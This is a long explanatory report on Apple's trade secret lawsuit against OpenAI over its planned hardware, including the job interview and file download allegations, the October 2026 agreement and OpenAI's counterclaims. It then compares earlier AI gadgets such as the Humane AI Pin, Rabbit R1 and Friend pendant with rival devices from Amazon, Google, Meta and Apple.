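Four of the six claims rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law. Under the Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. Apple also has to prove misappropriation. A defendant misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft or persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, or by disclosing or using it without consent. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, of the wrongdoing. The Act allows a company to buy a rival's product and take it apart, or to work out the same idea independently.

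Improperly acquiring a trade secret is enough for liability, so Apple can win against Liu by proving that he knowingly took secret files, without showing that he used them at OpenAI. Winning against OpenAI is harder, because Apple has to show that the company itself acquired or used the secrets, or that it is legally responsible for what Liu did. Whether OpenAI used the secrets also affects what Apple can recover, since a secret that never influenced a product has probably earned OpenAI nothing.

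The other two claims are only against Liu and Tan, whom Apple accuses of breaking the confidentiality agreements they signed as employees. Apple could win these claims even if the documents aren't trade secrets, because a contract can make a document confidential even if it isn't valuable enough to count as a trade secret.

A preliminary injunction requires a different showing, because the judge has to act before anyone has proved the case. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Apple would have to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an order would serve the public interest. Federal courts in California sometimes accept a weaker case on the first point if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiff. Harm is often easier for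 the owner of a secret to show, since nobody can make information secret again once it has spread.

### The job interviews

Apple alleges that OpenAI uses job interviews with Apple's staff to collect Apple's trade secrets. OpenAI reportedly asked candidates to present a "Technical Deep Dive" with slides and told them to bring design files and prototypes. Interviewers wanted "Actual parts" for a "show and tell", including batteries, circuit boards and back glass in several colours. One candidate, surprised that people had brought such things, wrote that he "didn't know we could take those from the office".

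The complaint's most serious interview allegations concern Tan. Apple accuses him of using an internal code name to ask a candidate about the plan for an unannounced product. Apple also alleges that in another case, a candidate took screenshots and downloaded files about a highly confidential project in the hours before an interview, and that Tan then asked about the project.

OpenAI replies that Apple is presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. OpenAI's lawyers also argue that Tan followed the industry's common recruiting standards and that Apple is really suing to keep people from leaving.

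Much of the questioning sounds ordinary. An employer needs to know what an engineer has designed, and the engineer can hardly explain that without describing work for a previous employer. A battery from an iPhone already on sale is not secret, and Apple doesn't specify whether the parts people brought came from released products. The question involving the code name is harder to defend, because an interviewer can judge someone's ability without learning what Apple plans to do with an unannounced product. A former head of iPhone product design would presumably know that the answer was confidential. But OpenAI says Apple quoted the messages selectively, and the full conversations could put the question in a different light.

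Hiring the candidates was not itself illegal. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that California lets employees leave for a competitor, even if hundreds do. He said OpenAI would have a problem if the employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

### The files

The claims about Liu are the most specific in the case. He left Apple on 22 January 2026 and, Apple alleges, kept a work laptop. On about 9 February he found he could still open Apple's network storage because of a fault in the login system. He allegedly wrote "LOL" to a colleague still at Apple and called it "so funny". Over the following weeks, according to the complaint, he downloaded dozens of files while developing hardware for OpenAI. They included a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation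 on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards.

Apple also says Liu told the colleague which confidential material to study for her own OpenAI interview, and how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team". She joined OpenAI in April. Other departing employees allegedly emailed Apple documents to their personal accounts.

OpenAI, by contrast, says former colleagues asked Liu to help them find information they needed for their work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). It published extracts from text messages that appear to show this. OpenAI also says that many of the people Apple accuses were helping the company "at Apple's request".

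Both accounts could be partly true. A request for help might explain why Liu looked in Apple's storage, but it would not obviously explain several weeks of downloads or the interview advice. Even if its account is correct, Apple still has to connect the files to OpenAI's work. Apple admits that it has "virtually no visibility" into what happened at OpenAI, and says that only OpenAI and Liu know how they used the material.

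Apple also alleges that Tan and others gave recruits an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", that describes the company's security checks on departing staff. OpenAI allegedly advised recruits not to name their new employer and not to sign anything at the exit interview. It is common and legitimate to advise people not to sign papers without a lawyer, but much less so to share a rival's internal security instructions. The document would, however, be of little use in developing a product such as a speaker.

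### The metal finish

Apple's third main allegation concerns a multi-step metal finish that Apple spent years developing. Apple works on industrial design, including this finish, with an outside company whose contracts forbid it from doing Apple's confidential work for anyone else. Apple claims that OpenAI, directly or through io, misled the company into thinking that Apple had agreed to this, then had it apply the finish for OpenAI.

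If Apple can prove this, the finished metal would be evidence of use, and Apple would not need to trace a file through OpenAI's computers. Apple would still have to show that the process is secret. Customers can see and touch the finish on any Apple product, but that doesn't necessarily reveal how it was made. Apple has not publicly identified the partner or linked the finish to the speaker, which reportedly has a metal body.

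Apple also says OpenAI approached a power and battery supplier and used internal terms to ask about components only insiders would know about.

OpenAI's replies on Liu and the interviews are fairly specific, but Bloomberg's account of its motion to dismiss includes no reply on the metal finish. OpenAI did issue a general denial, saying "we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets", according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Brockman had told Stern much the same a few days earlier.

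### From the injunction request to the October hearing

On 3 August Apple asked Davila for a preliminary injunction to stop the defendants from acquiring, using or disclosing its confidential information. It also asked for faster discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, and for sworn testimony from Liu, Tan, two other OpenAI employees and representatives of the companies. OpenAI called the injunction request "completely unnecessary" in a blog post that night.

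Two days later OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the whole case. It argued that Apple had failed to show that it owned "a protectable trade secret" or to "plausibly allege misappropriation", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI also said it was building something "entirely new", KSL's *OpenAI seeks dismissal of Apple's trade secrets lawsuit* reported. Apple had called OpenAI's hardware business "rotten to its core", and OpenAI's lawyers used the same phrase to describe Apple's complaint.

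When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers whether the alleged conduct would break the law, without weighing the evidence. OpenAI's text messages about Liu therefore can't help this motion much, though they may matter a great deal at trial. OpenAI's better argument at this stage is that Apple has described its secrets too broadly. The complaint lists categories as wide as product design, testing and supply chain operations. Apple has good reason not to publish the details, but it will eventually have to identify the exact secrets to the court.

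OpenAI could also argue that Apple waited too long to sue. Some of Apple's claims go back to the months before Tan left in early 2024, and OpenAI has since spent heavily on hardware. In IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI* (2026), a lawyer named Dyck said this was probably OpenAI's strongest timing argument against the early allegations, but "still a very weak one". Later acts restart the period used to measure delay, and a company can rely on this defense only if it has behaved fairly itself.

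On 13 October Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster timetable. He called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The order also gave Apple testimony from OpenAI employees, but granted less overall than Apple had requested, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026).

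At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. He was more doubtful about Apple's request to inspect every device and file store that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that the company wanted to examine only a small number of people.

### The agreement and what followed

OpenAI avoided the injunction by agreeing not to use the disputed information while the case continues, as Mendes (2026) reports in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. A forensic image is a complete copy of a device's storage, which investigators can use to see when someone opened or copied a file and sometimes to recover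 deleted files.

The parties signed the agreement on 15 October and Davila approved it the next day. Under the terms reported in the Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), the defendants may not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential or trade secret information, and must preserve evidence. They also had 14 days to submit the images of devices and accounts containing Apple information for inspection by Apple's expert. Davila then declared the injunction request moot, meaning he no longer needed to decide it.

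Apple got most of what it wanted, and the terms cover confidential information even where it doesn't qualify as a trade secret. Because the judge approved the agreement, OpenAI could face penalties for breaking it. In return, OpenAI avoided a finding that Apple was likely to win, which would have been awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. In the iyO case, OpenAI had offered a promise that the judge thought too weak, and it ended up with both an injunction and a finding against it.

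Apple has since said that OpenAI has been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). OpenAI consented to the order, and Davila did not find that OpenAI had been using any of that information.

In late October, the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment and the devices and tools its employees use (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). Soon afterwards, he set a schedule under which the trial will not start before July 2027 (AppleInsider, *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027*, 2026).

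The motion to dismiss was still pending at the October hearing. Defendants usually file counterclaims with their formal answer to a complaint, which isn't due while such a motion is undecided. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, which may mean that the motion had been resolved by then.

### OpenAI's accusations against Apple

Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI accused Apple of benefiting from the same kind of theft. It told the court that an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" to personal accounts. The files allegedly contained images of unreleased hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI said the person had also presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to investigate before filing its own claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court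 Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

Apple said its policies prohibit using confidential information from people's former employers and that it had found no evidence to support OpenAI's account. It called the filing an attempt to distract from the evidence against OpenAI. The timing invites suspicion, but the accusation could still be true. If the employee did present the plans to executives, that would link the employee's actions to Apple more directly than Apple has publicly linked Liu's files to OpenAI.

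OpenAI filed its counterclaims six weeks later. The employee had spent only six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI says Apple learned about a new device and later hardware plans from the employee and used the information to protect its own market. OpenAI is also suing over Apple's alleged pressure on shared suppliers. The metal finisher that moved OpenAI's work to a night shift may or may not be the partner in Apple's complaint.

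In its counterclaims, OpenAI also accuses Apple of designing its employment practices to "trap" people and keep them from working on competitors' technology, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Countersues Apple For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* reported OpenAI's claim that Apple sets up departing employees to be accused of theft. OpenAI attributes Apple's behaviour to fear that OpenAI's devices will "outcompete Apple on what Apple views as its own turf".

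Apple rejects the counterclaims and maintains that OpenAI's employees took its information deliberately, as Free Press Journal reported. Apple could fear competition and welcome a chance to discourage resignations, and still have good evidence that particular people stole from it. The two sides agree on the scale of the movement, since OpenAI now says that 400 people have left Apple to join it.

To win its counterclaims, OpenAI has to persuade the court that engineering data, supplier information and pictures of unreleased products can be valuable trade secrets. Apple claims protection for much the same kinds of material, so OpenAI can hardly dismiss such material as trivial. It can still argue that Apple hasn't identified particular secrets or proved that anyone used them.

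### What a ban on using information would stop

Apple's complaint does not ask the court to ban any named OpenAI product. It asks for an order against possessing, using or disclosing its information, for the return of its property, and for money. The practical effect of such an order would vary with what OpenAI's staff do:

| What OpenAI might do | Would a ban on using Apple's secrets stop it? |
|---|---|
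| Open or copy Apple's confidential files | Yes |
| Apply Apple's secret metal finish to its own parts | Yes |
| Ask candidates for secrets about unreleased Apple products | Yes |
| Hire more people from Apple | No |
| Rely on engineers' general skill and experience | No |
| Use the same suppliers | No, except for processes and equipment reserved for Apple |
| Sell a device designed without Apple's secrets | No |

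The law gives hiring unusually strong protection. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just on what the person knows. California law also voids most noncompete agreements.

The hardest cases would involve what former Apple employees remember. Apple counts "negative know-how", or knowledge of what it tried and rejected, among its secrets. For example, a former Apple engineer might remember that a certain adhesive fails when a battery gets warm, and steer OpenAI's team away from it. Apple might call this the result of a secret test, even if the engineer thinks of it as experience. There would be no file to delete, and Apple might never find out.

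An earlier case in the same federal district shows that a judge can restrict an employee's work without stopping the product. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, sued Uber over roughly 14,000 files that an engineer had downloaded before leaving Waymo. The judge ordered the files returned and barred the engineer from Uber's work on lidar, a laser sensor, but let Uber's driverless car programme continue. The companies settled in 2018, and Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million.

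### What could happen to the first device

If OpenAI has never used Apple's secrets, as it says, the agreement alone shouldn't delay the speaker, because it would only require OpenAI not to use them. The trial would also come too late to block a launch in the first half of 2027.

The forensic images are a more immediate risk. If they show that Apple's circuit board files reached the speaker's designers, Apple could return to Davila and ask for an injunction against the product itself. The disruption to OpenAI would depend on where it had used the information. It could change a metal finish without redesigning the electronics, but it would still have to find another process, test it and perhaps replace parts it had already made. A new circuit board could take months because engineers would have to repeat their tests for heat, radio interference and reliability. Courts can also delay a product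 by roughly the amount of time its maker saved by using the stolen information.

A judge might instead let OpenAI sell the speaker and pay for the trade secrets it had used. Apple has asked for a reasonable royalty as an alternative measure of damages. If a jury found the misappropriation wilful and malicious, the court could also award punitive damages of up to twice that amount.

The lawsuit burdens OpenAI whether or not Apple wins. Engineers and managers have to find documents and give testimony in the last months before a launch. Suppliers that depend on Apple may become nervous about OpenAI's orders, and job candidates may hesitate to apply. The 14 people whose devices OpenAI agreed to copy would make up only about 3 percent of its hardware group even if they all belonged to it, but a small team can lose a lot of time if one of them designed an important part. The lawsuit poses much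 less danger to the assistant. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the dispute does not centre on AI models, so even a severe order about hardware would leave OpenAI free to keep improving the software its devices are meant to run.

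## Earlier AI gadgets: Humane, Rabbit and Friend

Even if Apple's lawsuit doesn't delay OpenAI's devices, people may not want them. Three start-ups have already tried to sell a device built around a chatbot, and none gained many long-term users.

### The Humane AI Pin

Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, a married couple who had both worked at Apple, founded Humane in 2018 and raised $230 million. Altman was among the investors, according to Fortune (2025). Humane's AI Pin went on sale in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. It was a small computer that attached to the wearer's clothes with a magnet and had its own mobile connection. The wearer could ask it questions, make calls, send messages or use its camera to identify an object. It had no screen, but a laser could project text onto the wearer's palm. Humane presented it as an alternative to the smartphone.

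The Humane Ai Pin got terrible reviews. Cult of Mac's *Humane Ai Pin review roundup* gathered several of them. The pin could take six seconds to answer a question about the weather, and it couldn't set a timer or read a calendar. David Pierce of The Verge estimated that half the calls he tried to make never went through. Joanna Stern, then at the Wall Street Journal, found that it tended to get hot, and Engadget's reviewer felt burned when its metal edge touched her skin. Quartz reported that Marques Brownlee, an influential YouTube reviewer, called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed".

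Buyers largely agreed. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins* cites internal sales documents that The Verge obtained in August 2024. Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year but had sold about 10,000, and customers had returned about 3,000 of them. From May to August, returns outnumbered purchases. The charging case also had faulty battery cells that could catch fire, according to Tom's Guide's *The Humane AI Pin is officially dead*.

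In February 2025 HP, which did not want the pin, bought Humane's software, its patents and most of its team for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. PYMNTS's *Humane, Whose AI Pin Flopped, to Sell Assets to HP* reported that Humane told owners it would switch off the servers on 28 February and delete their data. Many owners got no refund. 404 Media's *The Humane AI Pin* (2025) found that the main thing they could still do with the pin was check its battery level. In November 2026 the pin still could not make calls or answer questions, according to iXBT Live's *Humane AI Pin* (2026).

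### The Rabbit R1

Rabbit's chief executive, Jesse Lyu, introduced the R1 in January 2024 at CES, the electronics trade show in Las Vegas. The R1 is a bright orange, pocket-sized square with a small screen, a scroll wheel and a rotating camera. Rabbit designed it with Teenage Engineering, a Swedish electronics firm. It cost $199 with no subscription. Rabbit could keep the price low because all the processing happens in data centres, according to Dezeen's *Rabbit reimagines the digital experience with AI-powered R1 device*.

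Rabbit said the R1 would carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its "large action model" was supposed to operate apps and websites for users, so they could order a taxi or a meal by asking. The first 10,000 units sold out within a day, according to *building in public*, Rabbit's own timeline.

When deliveries began that April, the R1 could do little of this reliably. MacRumors' *Hands-On With the Rabbit r1 Pocket AI Assistant* (2024) found it cute but noted that an iPhone could already do most of what it did. Brownlee called it "barely reviewable", according to TechSpot. In September 2024 Lyu told Fast Company that about 100,000 people had bought an R1 and about 5,000 used it regularly, according to TechBriefly (2024). He said Rabbit had released the device unfinished to keep its momentum against much larger companies.

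The R1 barely outlasted the pin. Fortune (2024) reported that by November 2024 Rabbit had issued more than 20 software updates and was about to add a mode that let owners teach the device a task step by step. A year later, Tom's Guide's *What’s next for Rabbit?* (2025) found that the company had not paid several employees and contractors since July, and that three of its 26 staff were on strike. Lyu blamed regulatory trouble that had blocked a launch in India, and said new funding was on its way.

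Rabbit evidently found funding, because it was still operating in late 2026. The R1, which was supposed to replace apps, still cost $199 in September, when Downes (2026) wrote in *rabbit r1* that he didn't really get it but could imagine it being fun. The company's main product is now OS3, a software agent that works on the customer's own computers, with plans from $20 a month. People can reach it through a browser, the messaging app Telegram or an R1, according to Rabbit.

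### The Friend pendant

Friend offered company instead of help with tasks. Avi Schiffmann, who had recently left Harvard, began pitching the idea in 2023 and took pre-orders from July 2024 at $99. The pendant listens to the wearer's day and texts comments to their phone, sometimes unprompted. Schiffmann called it an expression of how lonely he had felt. MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* (2024) reported that the pendant would store its memories on the device and upload nothing. The version he eventually sold used Google's Gemini models to write its replies, according to Fortune (2025), so at least some of what it picked up had to leave the device.

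By October 2025, nine months after the planned launch, Friend had sold about 3,000 pendants for around $348,000 and shipped about 1,000 of them. Schiffmann had spent $1.8 million on the web address friend.com and more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway, according to The Gadgeteer (2026). The 11,000 posters were the subway's biggest campaign of the year, Fortune (2025) reported, and commuters wrote anti-AI messages on many of them. In October, Schiffmann turned the website into a free chatbot, according to Protos' *Friend AI spent millions on mimicking friendship*.

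Friend relaunched its pendant as "Friend 2.0" on 30 July 2026, the day after Brockman's interview with Stern appeared. The new version replies aloud through a speaker. Popa (2026), in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*, reported that it costs $249, up from $129, and keeps information about the wearer for only 30 days unless they pay $9.99 a month.

### Faults that better technology can fix

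In May 2025, Ive told Bloomberg that the AI Pin and the R1 were "very poor products" and complained of a lack of new thinking. He was not neutral, since he had just agreed to sell his own device company to OpenAI, but reviewers had reached the same verdict. Altman was in a more awkward position because he had invested in one of the two.

The reviewers disagreed about why the pin was poor. Most of those in Cult of Mac's roundup thought it was a good idea badly carried out. If they were right, OpenAI's better models and much larger budget should solve the problem. Wired suspected that even a pin that worked perfectly would be of little use, in which case better models and more money won't help.

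Technology has most clearly fixed the problem of slow replies. Every request to the pin travelled over a mobile network to Humane's servers and back. Siegler quotes The Verge's reviewer, who waited ten seconds for the pin to save a note and then heard a generic error message. OpenAI's current voice system can respond in under a second, and the speaker would normally use home Wi-Fi.

The pin's wrong answers had more than one cause. Gizmodo reported that when Brownlee asked who the Nets, a New York basketball team, were playing next, the pin found nothing, although a phone search turned up the answer at once. Wong, who reviewed the pin for Inverse, saw it fail on questions it had previously got right. When Pierce asked for a Beyoncé song, the pin read out an error message containing instructions meant for the software and a string of code in place of the "é". That fault seems to lie in the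 connection between the model and the music service, so a more knowledgeable model might not have helped him.

Assistants now search the web and use other software far more dependably, but they still make mistakes. Rabbit advertises that the R1 runs on the latest models, yet warns customers that it can't guarantee accurate answers. Such warnings are standard legal caution, but answers are harder to check on a speaker with no screen because it can't show where they came from.

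Battery life and heat matter less for OpenAI's home speaker than for Humane's pin, because the speaker can stay plugged in and nobody will wear it. The pin sat against the wearer's body and ran for about four hours, or nine with an extra battery clipped behind it. Poor software was partly to blame for the early gadgets' short battery life, since Rabbit says its first update improved the R1's battery performance by up to five times. OpenAI would still face some of the same difficulty when an owner unplugs the speaker.

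### Faults that would remain

The pin stopped working because Humane shut down its servers. OpenAI's speaker would have the same weakness if its main model runs in the cloud. OpenAI is far less likely than Humane to run out of money, but large companies also drop products that sell badly. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* explains that American consumer law does not clearly establish how long a company must support a connected device. A promise of, say, five years of service would reassure buyers more than any design feature.

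Servers also cost money for as long as people use the product. Schiffmann admitted that each active Friend user cost him "an unfathomable amount of money". Rabbit sells the R1 with unlimited AI for a single payment, so its heaviest users cost the most to serve. A subscription helps the company cover these costs, but buyers have to keep paying after they buy the device. Over two years, Humane's pin cost $1,275 before accessories and taxes, and Friend 2.0 with paid memory costs about $489. OpenAI has not announced whether its speaker will need a subscription.

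Public dislike of being recorded hurt Friend much more than the others. Part of the anger at the posters came from commuters' unease about a pendant that always listens, according to PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice*. The R1's camera, by contrast, faces into its case until the user asks for it, and the pin started listening only when the wearer touched it. Both devices still failed to win customers, so privacy doesn't explain those failures. A speaker that stays at home won't record strangers on the subway, but it will record the family and their guests and, like Friend 2.0, answer aloud in front of them.

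Jason England, who covered Rabbit's troubles for Tom's Guide, wrote that whenever he showed friends an R1 or a Friend pendant, they asked why it existed when they had a phone. Lyu partly agreed, telling England that "no one wants to carry two devices" but that Rabbit had never expected people to carry the R1 everywhere. Tony Fadell, the former Apple executive who thinks OpenAI needs hardware to collect context, made a similar criticism in a talk at MIT in autumn 2026. According to Sina's *“iPod之父”法德尔分析Rabbit R1等初代AI设备为何失败* (2026), he held up the R1, the AI Pin and the Limitless pendant and argued that they had failed because they met no real need.

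The R1's later history is the best evidence for Fadell's view. According to Yanko Design's *Rabbit R1’s OpenClaw Update Could Be Its Most Important Moment Yet*, two years of updates had made it functional enough by January 2026 to support a renewed community of users and developers. The models behind it had also improved enormously, and many of the original complaints no longer applied, but it was still a product for enthusiasts. But bad first reviews may also have ruined its chances, and Rabbit, which couldn't pay its staff, was in no position to advertise a second launch. OpenAI can afford to advertise, though it may not get a second chance with reviewers either.

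Lyu's objection applies less to a home speaker, since nobody has to carry it around all day. The question England's friends asked still applies, because most people have their phones within reach at home and ChatGPT is already on many of them.

### A small AI device that sold well

Plaud, a company founded in 2023, has sold many AI gadgets. Its best-known product is a $159 voice recorder the size of a credit card that attaches to the back of a phone. It records conversations, which AI models then transcribe and summarise. *Plaud Surpasses $100 Million In ARR* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that Plaud announced in June 2026 that it had more than 2 million users in over 170 countries. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had grown from $1 million to $100 million within two years. That is roughly $50 a year per user.

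Sacra's *$250M/year Granola for plumbers* estimated Plaud's annualized revenue at about $250 million as early as September 2025. Plaud is a private company, and this is an outside estimate that probably includes sales of its recorders. Even Plaud's own lower figure is more than ten times what Humane earned from the pin.

Plaud's customers include doctors, lawyers, plumbers and travelling salespeople, who do much of their work face to face, where note-taking software for video calls is no use. They already have to write up those conversations, so they can easily judge whether the recorder is worth $159. Phones can also record and transcribe speech, so Plaud's sales are evidence against the view that people will never buy a device that duplicates their phone. Like Friend, the recorder captures other people's voices, but it hasn't provoked anything like the reaction to Friend's subway posters.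 A visible recorder on the table during a meeting has an obvious purpose, and the people present can object to it.

A gadget with a narrow purpose can still fail. Limitless, which made the third gadget in Fadell's talk, sold a $99 pendant that also recorded and summarised meetings. Meta bought the company in December 2025 and promptly wound down sales of the pendant, according to Sacra's *Pendant Form Factor Undermines Success*. Plaud may have benefited as much from choosing customers who earn money from their conversations as from keeping its recorder simple.

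OpenAI is reportedly pitching its speaker as a general productivity tool for busy people, which is closer to Humane's pitch than to Plaud's. Buyers would more easily justify the price of a speaker meant for a specific job, such as hands-free help in the kitchen.

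## Competing devices from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple

The start-ups had to persuade people to buy a new kind of device from an unfamiliar company. OpenAI's larger competitors already sell millions of speakers and glasses, and have spent the past two years putting better AI into them. One of Amazon's newest speakers is very similar to the one OpenAI is reportedly building.

### Amazon

Amazon has sold Echo speakers, which run its voice assistant Alexa, since 2014. In 2025 it introduced Alexa+, which uses several large language models, including Amazon's own Nova family and Anthropic's Claude. On 28 October 2026 it announced five new products for Alexa+, ranging from a $99.99 Echo Dot to a 16-inch display (Amazon, 2026).

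The Echo Studio with Home Camera went on sale the same day for $249.99. It has no screen. Owners can hold up a board game and ask Alexa to explain the rules, show it a box of cereal to reorder, or check on the room from their phone. Kerns (2026) reports in *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera* that the camera is the only difference from the $219.99 Echo Studio. Amazon still sells the older version "for those who prefer no camera", according to Popa (2026) in *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see*.

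OpenAI's speaker would therefore no longer stand out for having a camera and no screen. It would still have a battery and moving parts, whereas the Echo Studio has to stay plugged in. The Echo will almost certainly sound better. Its 3.5-inch woofer, which plays the low notes, is wider than a hockey puck.

Alexa+ already does a few things without being asked. MacRumors' *Amazon Unveils New Echo Speakers with Alexa+ AI and Omnisense Technology* (2025) gives two of Amazon's examples: a reminder when a particular person walks into the room, and an alert that the garage is unlocked after 10 p.m. Neowin's *Amazon unveils next-gen AI-powered Echo devices built for Alexa+* lists cameras, microphones, ultrasound and Wi-Fi radar among the sensors behind this, which Amazon calls Omnisense. Both examples respond to a single event in the house, which is much easier than noticing that a delayed flight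 clashes with a dinner.

A chip inside the speaker detects the wake word and filters out noise. The Echo Studio's more powerful chip can also run some language and vision models, but Alexa+ still runs mostly on Amazon's servers.

Amazon says that "hundreds of millions" of customers use "the new Alexa experiences" and talk to Alexa two to three times more. The customer count is vague because Alexa+ also runs on televisions, in a phone app and on a website, and Amazon doesn't explain how often someone has to use it to be counted.

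Amazon's wearables are minor products by comparison. The company has sold Echo Frames, glasses with speakers and microphones but no camera. In 2025 it agreed to buy Bee, a start-up whose $50 wristband records and summarises conversations.

### Google

In October 2025 Google announced the Google Home Speaker, a $99.99 device that has microphones but no camera and runs Google's Gemini models. Google scheduled the release for spring 2026, and according to Vice's *Echo, Echo, Echo… You Hear That?* (2025), the wait let Amazon beat Google "to the punch". Google also began bringing Gemini to its older speakers, so many households could try the new assistant without buying a new speaker. Open-ended conversation required a subscription starting at $10 a month.

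Google's glasses are newer. Izadi (2026) announced on 12 November, in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, that customers could pre-order them. Samsung engineered the glasses, which have a 12-megapixel camera, and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames. They go on sale on 10 December in the United States and South Korea and also work with iPhones, according to Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026).

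AiSeek's *Google Opens Reservations for Gemini-Powered Eyewear, Starting at $395* (2026) lists Meta's glasses from $379, $16 less than the cheapest Gemini pair. Gentle Monster's frames start at $449. *Google and Samsung's smart glasses are here, and they're cheaper than Meta's* (Bonggolto, 2026) presents price as an advantage, but this holds only against Meta's more expensive models.

The research firm IDC (2026) thinks Google's main strength is an assistant that people already have on their phones, with access to their photos and routines. OpenAI could claim much the same advantage with ChatGPT, though ChatGPT has less access to the phone.

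### Meta

Meta makes its glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. Most models have a camera, microphones and small speakers in the arms, but no display. The wearer can take a picture, listen to music, or ask Meta AI about whatever is in front of them. The glasses connect through a phone to Meta's servers, where the larger AI models run. The glasses can read incoming messages aloud but otherwise mostly operate on request.

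EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta shipped 7.4 million of the 8.7 million sent out worldwide that year, according to Apple World Today's *Omdia* (2026). Meta also sells glasses with a small screen in one lens, which launched at $799 in September 2025. TelecomLead reports that Meta shipped about 84,000 of them that year, when supply was short.

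Growth in AI glasses slowed in the autumn of 2026. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) reports that AI glasses revenue almost doubled in the second quarter, but its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that wearables revenue rose only 20 percent in the third. The figures aren't fully comparable because the third-quarter total of €486 million also includes glasses that work as hearing aids, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Still, a Reuters report in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* describes a slowdown in the Ray-Ban models themselves.

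Some customers may have been waiting for the new models that Meta and EssilorLuxottica unveiled on 23 September, a week before the quarter ended, according to ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica et Meta dégainent de nouveaux modèles de lunettes connectées* (2026). The Christmas quarter should show whether demand has weakened, although Google's glasses will also be on sale by then.

### Apple

Apple announced the HomeView, its first smart display, on 13 October 2026. It has a 7-inch touchscreen, recognises faces and controls doorbells, thermostats and locks, according to The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026). One version sits on a dome-shaped speaker and the other hangs on a wall. Both cost $299 (Voorhees, *Apple Unveils HomeView*, 2026). Apple began taking orders on the day of the announcement and set the launch for 13 November.

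*Apple's $299 HomeView Smart Display Launches On November 13 in Select Markets* (Giret, 2026) reports that the release excludes the European Union, among other places, because Apple doesn't yet offer the rebuilt Siri there. OpenAI could face a similar obstacle, since it is also building a device that is of little use without its assistant.

The new Siri uses Google's Gemini models under the agreement Apple reached in January 2026. Apple said then that its AI features would still run partly on people's devices and partly on Private Cloud Compute, servers Apple designed so that it can't see the data they handle. *At Long Last, Apple's Much Awaited HomeView Is Finally Revealed* (Jewiss, 2026) reports that the HomeView has an A18, a chip Apple first used in the iPhone 16. That gives it far more computing power than most speakers need to answer questions through a server.

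Apple's HomeView has a screen, so it can show a recipe that OpenAI's screenless speaker would have to read aloud.

### Chinese makers

China was the second-largest market for AI glasses in 2025, with almost a million units, according to CnTechPost's *Global AI glasses shipments surge as China market accelerates* (2026). The Chinese companies Rokid and Xiaomi ranked second and third in the world, far behind Meta. Chinese companies had 71 percent of the market for glasses with displays, their strongest category. In 2026 the Chinese government added smart glasses to a programme that subsidises people who trade in old goods for new ones.

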